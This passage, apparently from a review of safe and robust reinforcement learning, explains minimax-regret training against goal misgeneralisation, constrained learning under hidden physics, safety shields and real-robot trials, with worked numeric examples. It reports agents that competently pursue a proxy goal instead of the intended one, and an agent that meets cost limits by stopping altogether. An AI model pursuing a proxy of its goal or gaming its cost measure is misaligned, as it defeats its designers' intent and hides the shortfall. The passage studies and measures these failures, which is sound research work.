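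The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after deployment is within ε of the best, however common the distinguishing levels become. Because the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one at deployment. If the teacher finds the worst levels only approximately, the bound loosens by the amount of regret it misses.

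This theorem arguably assumes most of what it proves, because coming within ε of minimax regret is much harder than coming within ε of the best average. If distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training, the average shortfall must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01 within those levels. But near-minimax regret is still the right target, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of minimax regret.

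The guarantee doesn't hold for teachers that choose the levels with the lowest return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this maximin approach can permit goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little or no reward, such as random mazes with no path to the cheese.

### How rare the informative levels can be

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three tasks. In the second task, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training levels usually have three keys and ten chests, so the mouse does best by collecting every key. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, where a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

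| Task | Share at which random sampling works | Regret-seeking training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version works at 1%, and some work below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Works at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Depends on how the teacher estimates regret |

Below these shares, agents trained by random sampling still did well on ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels they earned little true reward but would have scored highly on the proxy goal, so they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the earlier CoinRun study, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels was enough to prevent the problem, which suggests the threshold depends heavily on the task. Longer training helped only slightly in the dish task.

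The regret-seeking methods did better because they replayed distinguishing levels much more often than those levels came up at random. The experiments compared two kinds of teacher: PLR, which can only replay levels that the generator has already produced, and ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions with high regret. They also compared two ways of estimating regret. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other uses the true best return instead, calculated by an algorithm that solves each maze exactly.

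ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in all three tasks at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with the estimate was the least reliable of the regret-seeking methods overall, but in the keys task, ACCEL with the estimate did worse than random sampling. An agent that hoards keys rarely does well in a level with few chests, so its best past return there is also low, which makes its estimated regret small even though its true regret is large. For example, if the best possible return is 3 and the agent has never scored above 1 and now averages 0.9, its estimated regret is 0.1 but its true regret is 2.1. The teacher will then select ordinary levels in which the agent's scores merely vary more. ACCEL's ability to edit levels probably made this worse, because it could produce many more of the levels that the error favored.

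Neither teacher can replay a kind of level that never occurs. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, ACCEL worked only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but the generator or the edits must be able to produce a level that exposes it.

The reward must also be correct in these rare levels. Alice, the engineer who forgot to penalise lava, wrote a reward that worked for dirt and grass. A regret-seeking teacher that could add lava to the map would have measured regret with her faulty reward and trained the robot to take shortcuts across the lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward is reliable in unusual cases, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

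They are nevertheless optimistic about more capable systems, arguing that better learning algorithms should also make better teachers, which can find or create rare levels that expose a wrong goal. The keys task gives some reason for doubt, because the more flexible teacher did worse there when its estimate of regret was biased. A stronger teacher would help only if its estimate of regret also improved.

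### When no policy can avoid regret

The second theorem assumes that the policy can see the level. If the level is partly hidden, even the best policy may have some regret in every mixture of levels. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the weaker result that the shortfall after deployment is at most ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest regret achievable on the levels met after deployment.

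The bridge shows how large g can be. Without inspection, the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve is 4.8. If one bridge in ten is weak after deployment, always crossing has an average regret of 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, the lowest of any policy, so g is 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4. The minimax-regret robot loses exactly this much, averaging 4.6 where a robot that always crosses averages 7. If every bridge is weak, a robot that always takes the road has no regret, so g rises to 4.8.

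With inspection, the largest regret falls to 1. No policy has an average regret below 1 when one bridge in ten is weak, so g is zero and the full guarantee holds again. A sensor or a safe test can therefore improve this kind of training more than a better teacher can. Where neither is available, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement, based on 2024 work by Beukman and colleagues, that keeps reducing regret on the remaining levels once the worst case can't improve.

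The mouse and fruit tasks differ in what the agent knows when it has to choose. The mouse can see the cheese, so it can learn to look for it without doing any worse in levels where the cheese is in the corner. Extra practice on rare levels doesn't change its best behaviour in the other levels. In the last room of the fruit task, apple levels and banana levels look identical, so whatever the agent learns from one kind also changes what it does in the other.

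A payload lies between these cases, because the robot can't see its weight at first but can infer it after a few movements. Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often each value of a hidden variable occurs does not change the best action once the history has revealed the value, as long as training includes every value that can occur. A teacher that favours heavy loads could therefore make the robot too cautious in its first movements, but should not affect its best actions after it has worked out the weight.

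Many tasks have both visible and hidden variables, and the designer can treat them separately. For the delivery robot, a teacher could freely choose the river's width or whether a plank is visibly missing. It would sample hidden rot at its real frequency, or use SAMPLR's correction if the robot needs practice on a bridge that has begun to sag.

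## Simulated robots with hidden physics and explicit safety limits

In a physics simulator, a researcher can make a robot heavier or a floor more slippery by changing one number. The robot's sensors measure its position and speed but not that number, so the robot has to infer the number from its own movements or behave safely whatever the value. Several recent methods take one of these approaches while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior under a stated limit. Their designers have tested them only in simulation.

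### Hidden parameters and a limit on cost

A hidden-parameter MDP is a contextual MDP in which the hidden variable, such as mass, friction or damping, changes how the environment responds to actions. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris developed the model in the early 2010s to describe families of related tasks. In 2019, work followed on single-episode transfer, in which the agent must identify the parameter and use it before its only episode ends. In 2020, Perez and colleagues generalised the model to hidden variables that also affect the reward.

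Suppose a 10 kg robot travels at 1 m/s and its brakes exert a force of 25 N. It stops in 0.20 m, but with a 5 kg load it needs 0.30 m. The robot can discover the load before it has to brake, because a push of 20 N accelerates it at 2 m/s² when empty and 1.3 m/s² when loaded. Grip is harder to discover in advance, for example on black ice.

The constrained version of the model adds a safety cost and a limit d. Many training methods then maximise

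V − λ(C − d),

where V is the expected return, C is the expected cost and λ is a penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent can choose between a fast policy with a return of 100 and a cost of 30, and a slow one with a return of 50 and a cost of 8. The fast policy scores higher until λ passes 50/22, or about 2.3. However, the program measures the cost in the training variants, so a policy that meets the limit there may exceed it on a robot with weaker brakes.

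### Disturbing the robot in training

In a method Yang and colleagues published in 2023, an agent called the guide first learns to move around a simulator safely, without a task. It then supervises a second agent, the student, which learns the real task in the target environment. The method's safety guarantee assumes that everything relevant to safety works the same way in the simulator and the target environment. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) drops this assumption.

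Zubia and colleagues train the guide while disturbing its actions. With a noise weight of 0.29, for example, the simulator carries out a blend of 71 per cent the guide's chosen action and 29 per cent random noise. Changes in physics have a similar effect. A robot that becomes 1.5 times as heavy accelerates only two-thirds as much from the same push, as if a third of the push were missing. They also tried an adversary that picks the disturbances to raise the cost, and a bonus for varied actions. The guide earns a reward for distance travelled, because otherwise it could meet its cost limit by standing still and would have little to teach the student.

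By their theorem, every bounded set of target environments has a distance δ such that a guide stays within its cost limit in all of them if it does so under all dynamics that differ from the simulator's by at most δ. The theorem assumes that both environments allow the same actions, that the target's cost limit is at least as high as the simulator's, and that the guide can ignore the target task's extra observations without losing anything relevant to safety. The proof sets δ to the distance between the simulator and the furthest target environment, so the theorem nearly restates the definition of a robust guide. It doesn't specify how much noise will cover a given δ, and a guide that is safe over such a wide range may not exist.

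The tests used a small simulated robot that had to avoid hazards and, in one task, movable vases. Zubia and colleagues evaluated each guide under 64 combinations of mass and friction, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values.

| Task | Cost limit in training | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, 29% noise | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, 29% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 3 | 317 | 0.1 |
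| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 96 | 269 | 18 |
| Eight hazards, eight vases | 25 | 537 | 859 | 89 | 168 |

Noise solved the simplest task and helped greatly in the second, but it made the hardest one worse. With 12 per cent noise, however, the worst cost fell to 90 in the hardest task and rose to 874 in the simplest. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of guides, so we can't tell from the figures how cost depends on the amount of noise. In the two harder tasks, no guide in the published tables stayed within the training limit under every combination.

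In the target environment, the student acts until it incurs its first cost, and the guide then takes over. The guide can therefore limit harm after the first mistake, but it can't prevent that mistake. Zubia and colleagues compared the guided student's costs in the first 2,000 steps with those of a student that learned without a guide. For one type of student with noise-trained guides, costs averaged over all 64 combinations were 75 to 92 per cent lower. In the worst combination, the reduction was sometimes as small as 6 per cent.

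They also trained students fully in the five-hazard task with 1.5 times the normal mass and half the normal friction. The student with a noise-trained guide was almost completely safe from the start and began with a much higher return than one with an ordinary guide. But the student of one guide that was safe on its own under all 64 combinations started very badly in the hardest ones. A careful guide may rarely visit the positions in which a clumsy student hands over control, and so have little practice getting out of them.

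### A shield that learns the physics

A policy without access to the robot's mass always has to drive as if the robot might be heavy. If the mass can be inferred, this caution is needed only when the robot is heavy. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) presents a shield that infers such properties while the robot moves.

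The shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, which adds up fixed patterns of motion with adjustable weights:

ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

Neural networks learn the patterns g in advance from 1,000 recorded episodes. In use, the program adjusts only the weights b to best fit the episode's recent movements. In a simplified version with one pattern, a push of u changes the speed by bu. Suppose pushes of 1 and 2 changed the speed by 0.5 and 1.1. The least-squares estimate is b = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.54, so the model predicts a change of 1.62 for a push of 3. A heavier robot would have a smaller b. The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can adapt its driving to them.

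During training, the method penalises actions in risky regions. The penalty is the policy's probability of acting in such a region, multiplied by the expected future cost there and divided by the policy's overall expected cost. Policies that never incur a cost have no penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which of these policies is best.

The formula can penalise a dangerous action less than a milder one if the policy rarely takes the dangerous action. Suppose a policy takes an action with an expected cost of 4 1% of the time, and otherwise takes one with an expected cost of 1. Its overall expected cost is 1.03. The penalty is 0.04/1.03, or about 0.04, for the dangerous action and 0.99/1.03, or about 0.96, for the milder one. Kwon and colleagues regard this preference for rarely tried actions as useful exploration, but here it favours the more dangerous action.

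Once the robot is in use, the shield chooses each action as follows:

1. If the robot is so far from every obstacle that one step can't bring it too close, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and forecasts the clearance after each one, usually one or two steps ahead.
3. It subtracts an error margin from each forecast and keeps the actions that still leave the required clearance.
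4. It chooses at random among the best of these. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the highest forecast after subtracting the margin, so the robot always acts.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.20 m from a pillar, and the shield forecasts that an action will leave a clearance of 0.30 m. Early in the episode, the error bound is 0.06 m. The forecasts of the robot's position and the pillar's position could each be wrong by up to this much, so the shield subtracts a margin of 0.12 m. The remaining 0.18 m is below the limit, so the shield blocks the action. After more data have improved the model, the error bound falls to 0.03 m and the margin to 0.06 m. This leaves 0.24 m, so the shield permits the same action.

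The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses a record of past forecast errors. For a bound that holds at least 98 per cent of the time, the basic method sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.98(n + 1), rounded up. With 100 errors, this is the 99th smallest. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. It exceeds the bound only if its rank is 100 or 101, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The method requires no knowledge of the robot's physics, but a 98 per cent bound requires at least 49 past errors.

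The paper's theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to δ + e(1 − δ), where δ is the allowed chance that a forecast error exceeds the bound and e is the share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2 per cent. If the shield always finds a safe action, the limit is 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. If it finds none on 5 per cent of steps, the limit rises to 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 69 in 1,000.

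The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, on four tasks each. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were drawn from the range 0.3 to 1.7. The experiments added the shield and the training penalty to RCPO, a standard algorithm that includes a penalty for violations in the reward. The table gives the share of unsafe steps in one set of tests.

| Robot and task | RCPO alone | With shield and penalty, 5 candidates | With shield and penalty, 10 candidates |
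|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50% | 2.27% | 2.29% |
| Point, press a button | 1.69% | 2.43% | 1.98% |
| Point, push an object | 0.63% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Point, follow a circle | 2.47% | 1.38% | 2.16% |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23% | 2.12% | 1.84% |
| Car, press a button | 1.89% | 1.86% | 1.92% |
| Car, push an object | 0.60% | 0.75% | 0.86% |
| Car, follow a circle | 1.58% | 1.28% | 1.44% |

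With five candidates, the share of unsafe steps fell in six tasks and rose in two. With ten, it fell in four and rose in four. Most of these differences are no larger than the reported spread across the three seeds. These results fall short of the paper's main claim that the method consistently lowers costs. RCPO alone already had less than 2 per cent unsafe steps in five of the eight tasks, so even the theorem's best case would be a small improvement there.

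Kwon and colleagues report better results than six other safe-learning algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden parameters. They also tested parameter values outside the training range (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5) and added more obstacles. In their plots, the combined method kept a high return with few unsafe steps, while the baselines with the fewest unsafe steps had lower returns. The full safety check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps and added 5 to 45 per cent to an episode's computing time.

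### When the margin's guarantee fails

Each state of a moving robot depends on the one before, and the policy reacts to what happens, so the forecast errors are not exchangeable. Kwon and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the bound when errors exceed it too often and narrows it when they exceed it too rarely. This controls how often the bound fails over a long run, but it doesn't guarantee 98 per cent coverage at any particular step.

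The failures may also occur when the robot is most at risk. If the robot passes close to an obstacle on 2 per cent of its steps, and the model is wrong on exactly those steps, the bound holds 98 per cent of the time but fails whenever the robot is near an obstacle.

Choosing between forecasts increases the risk of acting on one that is too optimistic. Suppose each of ten candidate actions has a 2 per cent chance of a forecast that is too optimistic by more than the margin. If these errors are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the ten forecasts has such an error. The shield ranks actions by forecast clearance, so it tends to select an action whose clearance is overestimated. This may be partly why checking more candidates didn't reliably make the robot safer.

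The bound is also missing at the start of each episode, when the robot knows least about its physics. For the first 100 steps, or a tenth of a 1,000-step episode, the program collects forecast errors without applying the margin. The theorem holds no matter how many accidents happen in those steps, because it averages over an infinitely long run.

The 2026 theorem for cascade systems instead bounds the chance of staying safe for a whole run. For a run of 1,000 steps, a 98 per cent chance of staying safe throughout is much stronger than a 2 per cent limit on unsafe steps, which allows 20 unsafe steps in every run. However, a hidden load that slows the motors' response would weaken this guarantee, because the inner controller would track the policy's commands less closely.

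### Matching caution to what the robot knows

A fixed error margin can be too small at the start of an episode and too large later. The method in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, by Han and Feng, calculates how cautious the robot needs to be, given its current uncertainty.

Suppose the robot's estimate of the hidden variable has an expected error of ε, and each unit of error can add at most L to the expected cost. The robot must then be cautious enough to lower its expected cost by Lε. If L is 4 and ε starts at 0.5, it needs a reduction of 2. Once more data have lowered ε to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4 is enough. Han and Feng estimate these quantities in advance from simulations. They use the median across simulated variants to keep the method simple, so about half of the variants will have larger errors than the method allows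 for.

The program makes the robot more cautious by giving more weight to the worst predicted outcomes. A network predicts a distribution of future costs for each action. If an action's possible costs are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, with equal probability, its average cost is 10, which just meets a limit of 10. At a caution setting of 0.6, the program leaves out the lowest 60 per cent of outcomes and averages the other two, which gives 19, above the limit. It then adjusts the action in small steps to lower this average, while trying to preserve the reward and stay close to the original action. The same setting determines how much of the adjustment is applied. At 0.6, the program applies only 60 per cent of it, so the robot may still take an action whose average on this measure is over the limit.

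Han and Feng tested the method on PointGoal2, a navigation task with obstacles, and on a simulated car in a line of traffic. They compared it with training under normal physics only, domain randomisation, training against disturbed sensor readings, and SPiDR, which estimates cost pessimistically during training. All the methods had costs near or below the limits in training. The table shows the results after transfer.

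| Method | PointGoal2 return | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | Driving return | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| Normal physics only | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Disturbed sensor readings | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |

In PointGoal2, only the new method stayed within the limit, but its return was little more than half that of the agent trained under normal physics. In driving, SPiDR also met the limit. The returns in driving varied so much that their ranking is uncertain.

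Inferring the hidden variable seems to have lowered the cost more than adjusting the caution did. With inference but no extra caution, the cost in PointGoal2 was 10.1, compared with 29.6 for the agent trained under normal physics. Adding the caution lowered it to 8.9. The extra caution mattered most at the start, when the robot had little data. Without it, the cost began above the limit and fell as the estimate improved.

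These tests went outside the training range. The simulated cars trained with brakes at 50 to 100 per cent of normal strength, but after transfer their brakes were at 20 to 50 per cent. Han and Feng also tested three levels of changed physics in PointGoal2, and the average cost stayed below the limit at each level. Their theory assumes that the real environment lies within the training range, so it doesn't explain or guarantee these results.

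### Adapting from earlier episodes within a cost budget

In-context reinforcement learning also lets an agent carry information from one episode to the next without changing its weights. The trained network receives the history of earlier episodes as part of its input, and its behaviour changes as the history grows. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to SCARED, an in-context agent already trained to aim for a stated cost budget.

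At each step, the shield compares the budget left in the episode with the future cost it predicts for each candidate action. It uses the highest prediction from several networks to reduce the risk of underestimating the cost. If an action is predicted to exceed the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies its weight by e⁻ˣ. For example, if 3 units of budget are left and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 2 and 5, the second would exceed the budget by 2, so its probability falls from 50 to 12 per cent. If both actions would exceed the budget by the same amount, their probabilities don't change.

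The hidden variables in these experiments are locations and target speeds, and the robot's physics stays the same. In three navigation tasks, the agent cannot see the goal or the obstacles, which are near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. In the other two, the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots must match a hidden target speed. The test speeds are new but within the training range.

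In a simple dark room, the shield raised SCARED's average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered its cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For the Ant robot, the return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. HalfCheetah's cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but its return fell from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model's large prediction errors on this task made the shield too cautious. They also compared the method with an agent trained to imitate the learning of safe agents and with two methods that update their weights in each new task. These either failed to lower their costs consistently or lost a lot of return.

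In the two harder navigation tasks, the shield at first increased the cost. From the third episode with the Point robot and the second with the Car, it was safer than SCARED, with an average cost of 2.99 against 4.00 for Point and 2.37 against 2.95 for Car. The budget limits only the average cost over all episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. For example, costs of 9, 3, 1, 1 and 1 would meet a budget of 3. When the researchers varied the budget, the shielded agent usually stayed within it, except at budgets near zero.

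The paper's theorem covers one step at a time. If an action is predicted to leave 2 units of the budget unused, and the model's total error is at most 0.05, then at the next step some candidate action will have a predicted surplus of at least 1.95. If the agent took that action each time, the guaranteed surplus could still reach zero after 40 steps. The agent may also choose a different action, because the shield only makes exceeding the budget less likely. Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem does not certify safety over a whole episode.

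### What the benchmarks leave out

In all these experiments, the hidden variable stays fixed for at least an episode, but a real floor can change from dry to wet halfway across a room. If a robot has recorded 100 movements on a floor with a grip of 1.0 and then 10 on one with a grip of 0.3, a simple average gives an estimate of 0.94. Using only recent data would help the robot adapt faster, but would make its estimate noisier when the floor isn't changing. The error margin would also be out of date. In the pillar example, the shield permitted an action with a forecast clearance of 0.30 m and a margin of 0.06 m. If the robot slides 0.15 m further than expected, its real clearance is 0.15 m, below the required 0.20 m. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a move from dry to icy road, to future work.

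The benchmarks also let robots learn from mistakes that could end a real deployment, because a simulated robot that enters a hazard incurs a cost and can usually drive out again. The guides with costs above 800 probably spent hundreds of steps in hazards.

An irreversible accident can also bias the data that a shield relies on. Suppose one bridge in ten is weak, and a robot must cross 49 bridges to calibrate its forecasts, the minimum for a 98 per cent bound. Only about one robot in 175 would survive all 49 crossings. The survivors would have records of sound bridges only, which would give them a small error margin and no warning about weak ones. More such data would make the robot more confident without making the next crossing safer.

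The methods also require the designer to define the danger. Zubia and colleagues' guide takes over only after the simulator registers a cost, and the in-context shield subtracts each registered cost from its budget. Han and Feng's robot uses recorded costs to infer the hidden variable. The adaptive shield needs no cost signal during use, but it does need a formula for safe clearance and sensors that detect the obstacles. In the driving task, the cost depends only on how quickly the car is closing on the vehicle in front and how quickly the vehicle behind is closing on the car. A car that ran off the road while keeping a safe distance from both vehicles would therefore have a cost of zero.

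## Evidence from physical robots and deployed agents

A physical robot has worn parts and delayed sensors, and it moves on a floor whose grip nobody has measured. Its simulator may leave out some of these factors. Trials on real robots therefore test whether a method copes with hidden variables that its designers did not choose.

### A robot hand and a cube

In an early example, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the hand only had to learn to flip the cube over and rotate its top face by 90 degrees. The policy had a memory but never received the cube's size or friction as an input, so it had to infer them from how the cube moved.

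Training began in a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. A program then repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and drew the others at random. It widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Unlike a regret-seeking teacher, this program adds difficulty only once the policy can handle the current level.

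In each physical trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips, a task as hard as solving it. The trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or completed 50 moves. Each policy had ten trials.

| Training and sensing | Average moves completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
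| Fixed ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Widening ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Widening ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Widening ranges, months, best policy | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy with cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside a modified cube reported the angles of its faces. Two full successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. The best policies also trained for much longer than the others, and the team changed the simulation and the network during the project, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of widening the ranges.

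Turning a plain block to a series of target positions is a simpler task and gives a fairer comparison. With the same training time and settings, a policy trained on fixed ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation, and one trained on widening ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the fixed-range policy averaged 2.7 and the widening-range policy 13.3, so choosing by simulated score would have selected the policy that did worse on the real hand.

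The hand itself also changed. A policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 successes on the block task, but it averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again. They had since extended the rubber on the fingertips and altered a pulley in the wrist, among other things, and they think changes to the set-up explain the drop.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials to test whether the policy was inferring the physics. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory or changing the physics halfway through temporarily slowed it again. A separate network used the contents of the memory to predict whether a cube was larger than average with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but it did little better than guessing for mass.

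Failures also became rarer over a trial, but this is weaker evidence of learning because the simulated hands most prone to failure tend to drop out first. If half of the hands fail on 50 per cent of flips and the other half never fail, the failure rate drops from 25 per cent on the first flip to 17 per cent on the second without any learning. The researchers avoided this problem when they measured speed by including only trials that reached 50 flips.

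On the real hand, the researchers noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before it had learned how the cube behaved, but they did not measure this. Dropping a cube does no harm, but a robot carrying something fragile can't safely learn the object's weight by nearly dropping it.

### Inferring the ground from recent steps

The hand's memory learned to store physical properties only because this increased reward. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for legged robots that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, trains the inference directly. In simulation, one network compresses hidden physical properties, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a few numbers that a walking policy learns to use. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from about half a second of recent movement. The real robot uses the second network because the true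 values, such as the friction of a muddy path, are not available outside simulation.

In the reported trials, a small four-legged robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail and 80 per cent of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles. It had not been trained on stairs or sinking ground. The method suits mud, which changes how the legs move for many steps before the robot is in trouble, but it can't help with a rotten plank that feels sound until it breaks.

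### Turning disagreement into a safety penalty

The hand and the walking robot learned to complete a task, without a separate limit on harm. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit and estimates where the simulator is likely to understate the danger. At each simulated step, the program copies the robot's state and action into several other simulators with different randomly drawn physics. It calculates the variance of their predictions for each part of the next state and adds these variances up. It then multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds the result to the safety cost. Any standard algorithm for constrained training can use this inflated cost with the original limit. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within its limit.

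For example, suppose four simulators predict that a car taking a gentle turn will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m. The variance is 0.005, so with λ = 20 the penalty is 0.1. For a fast turn they predict 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 m, which raises the variance to 0.085 and the penalty to 1.7. The larger penalty discourages fast turns even if the car never crashed in simulation.

Ordinary domain randomisation can produce a policy that breaks a safety limit even when every simulator is almost right. Suppose that in every simulator, one action leads to an unsafe but rewarding state 51 per cent of the time and another does so 50 per cent of the time. The limit is 51 per cent, so training picks the first action. If both probabilities are one percentage point higher in reality, the robot exceeds the limit, because training left no margin for error. The excess is small in this example.

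As and colleagues prove how large the error can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average prediction error.

The prediction error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L is how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, an error of 1 cm at every step can add 0.99 to the cost. If the penalty always covers the worst such error, a policy that meets its cost limit in simulation also meets it in reality.

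But calculating that error requires data from the real robot, so the method uses disagreement between simulators instead. A second theorem bounds the worst error by the sum of three parts. One grows with the disagreement, and another shrinks as the number of simulators increases. The third depends on how far reality lies from the simulators as a group, and adding more simulators of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If they all leave out the same effect, they can agree and all be wrong, like the networks that had trained on the same digits. The weight λ then has to be large enough to compensate for the error that their disagreement misses.

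### Trials on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested the method on two machines. A remote-controlled car had to reach a target past three obstacles. It incurred a cost that grew with the energy of a collision, and an extra cost for leaving the arena. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint went beyond 75 per cent of its permitted angle. They ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1.

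On both machines, SPiDR's average cost was within the limit, while ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machine. A different learning algorithm gave the same result on the Go1. The paper by As and colleagues plots average costs but does not give the number of trials that broke the limit.

Caution did not always reduce performance. The car trained with ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the target, so the slower SPiDR car also earned more reward. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards.

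RAMU, a rival method for robust safe learning, completed only 12 per cent of its runs on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every run. But RAMU had trained on one standard simulation without randomised physics, which As and colleagues suspect caused the falls. They also tried a simpler remedy, training the car with a lower cost limit. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough, even with a limit of zero, which the training algorithm failed to meet.

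A simulated version of the car task helps explain the results. The test simulator included the forces between tyres and ground, but the training simulators did not. Only SPiDR stayed within the limit. Ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even when the range of throttle strengths was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The missing tyre forces could not make the training simulators' predictions differ, but those predictions probably differed most for fast driving, where tyre forces also matter most. This overlap would not exist for a hidden fault unrelated to speed, such as a misplaced obstacle sensor.

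The designers also used the real machines to choose the weight λ. Their procedure starts with the largest plausible value and lowers it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first trial is therefore safe only if the starting value is large enough, which the designer has to judge before collecting any real data. In the simulated comparison in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, the SPiDR agent sometimes avoided costs by stopping altogether.

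### How much a few trials can rule out

If a robot completes ten independent trials without a failure, a failure rate of up to 26 per cent is still compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. With five trials, the upper limit is 45 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require 299 trials without a failure. The same calculation applies to the physical trials of the humanoid and the drone by Mestres and colleagues.

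Trials provide even less evidence when they share a hidden variable. Suppose one bridge in ten is weak and a robot always crosses without inspecting. It has a 35 per cent chance of crossing ten different bridges without a collapse, but a 90 per cent chance of crossing the same bridge ten times, because a sound bridge holds every time. The five trials with the remote-controlled car all used the same car and started from roughly the same place. A car with more worn tyres might have behaved differently in all five.

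Selective reporting makes failure-free results even more common in published work. If five teams each run ten independent trials of a method that fails 10 per cent of the time, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one team sees no failures. If only teams that saw no failures publish, readers will conclude that the method is much safer than it is.

A single accident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, unless someone also recorded the runs that went well. It also can't show that another training method would have prevented the failure. That requires running both methods on the same machine and task, which As and colleagues did with SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation. Even then, the result applies only to the hidden conditions present in those runs.

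A team with little time on the real machine could instead measure the quantities that a theorem needs. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* gives a formula for the chance that a robot stays safe for a whole run when an inner controller follows the policy's commands:

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

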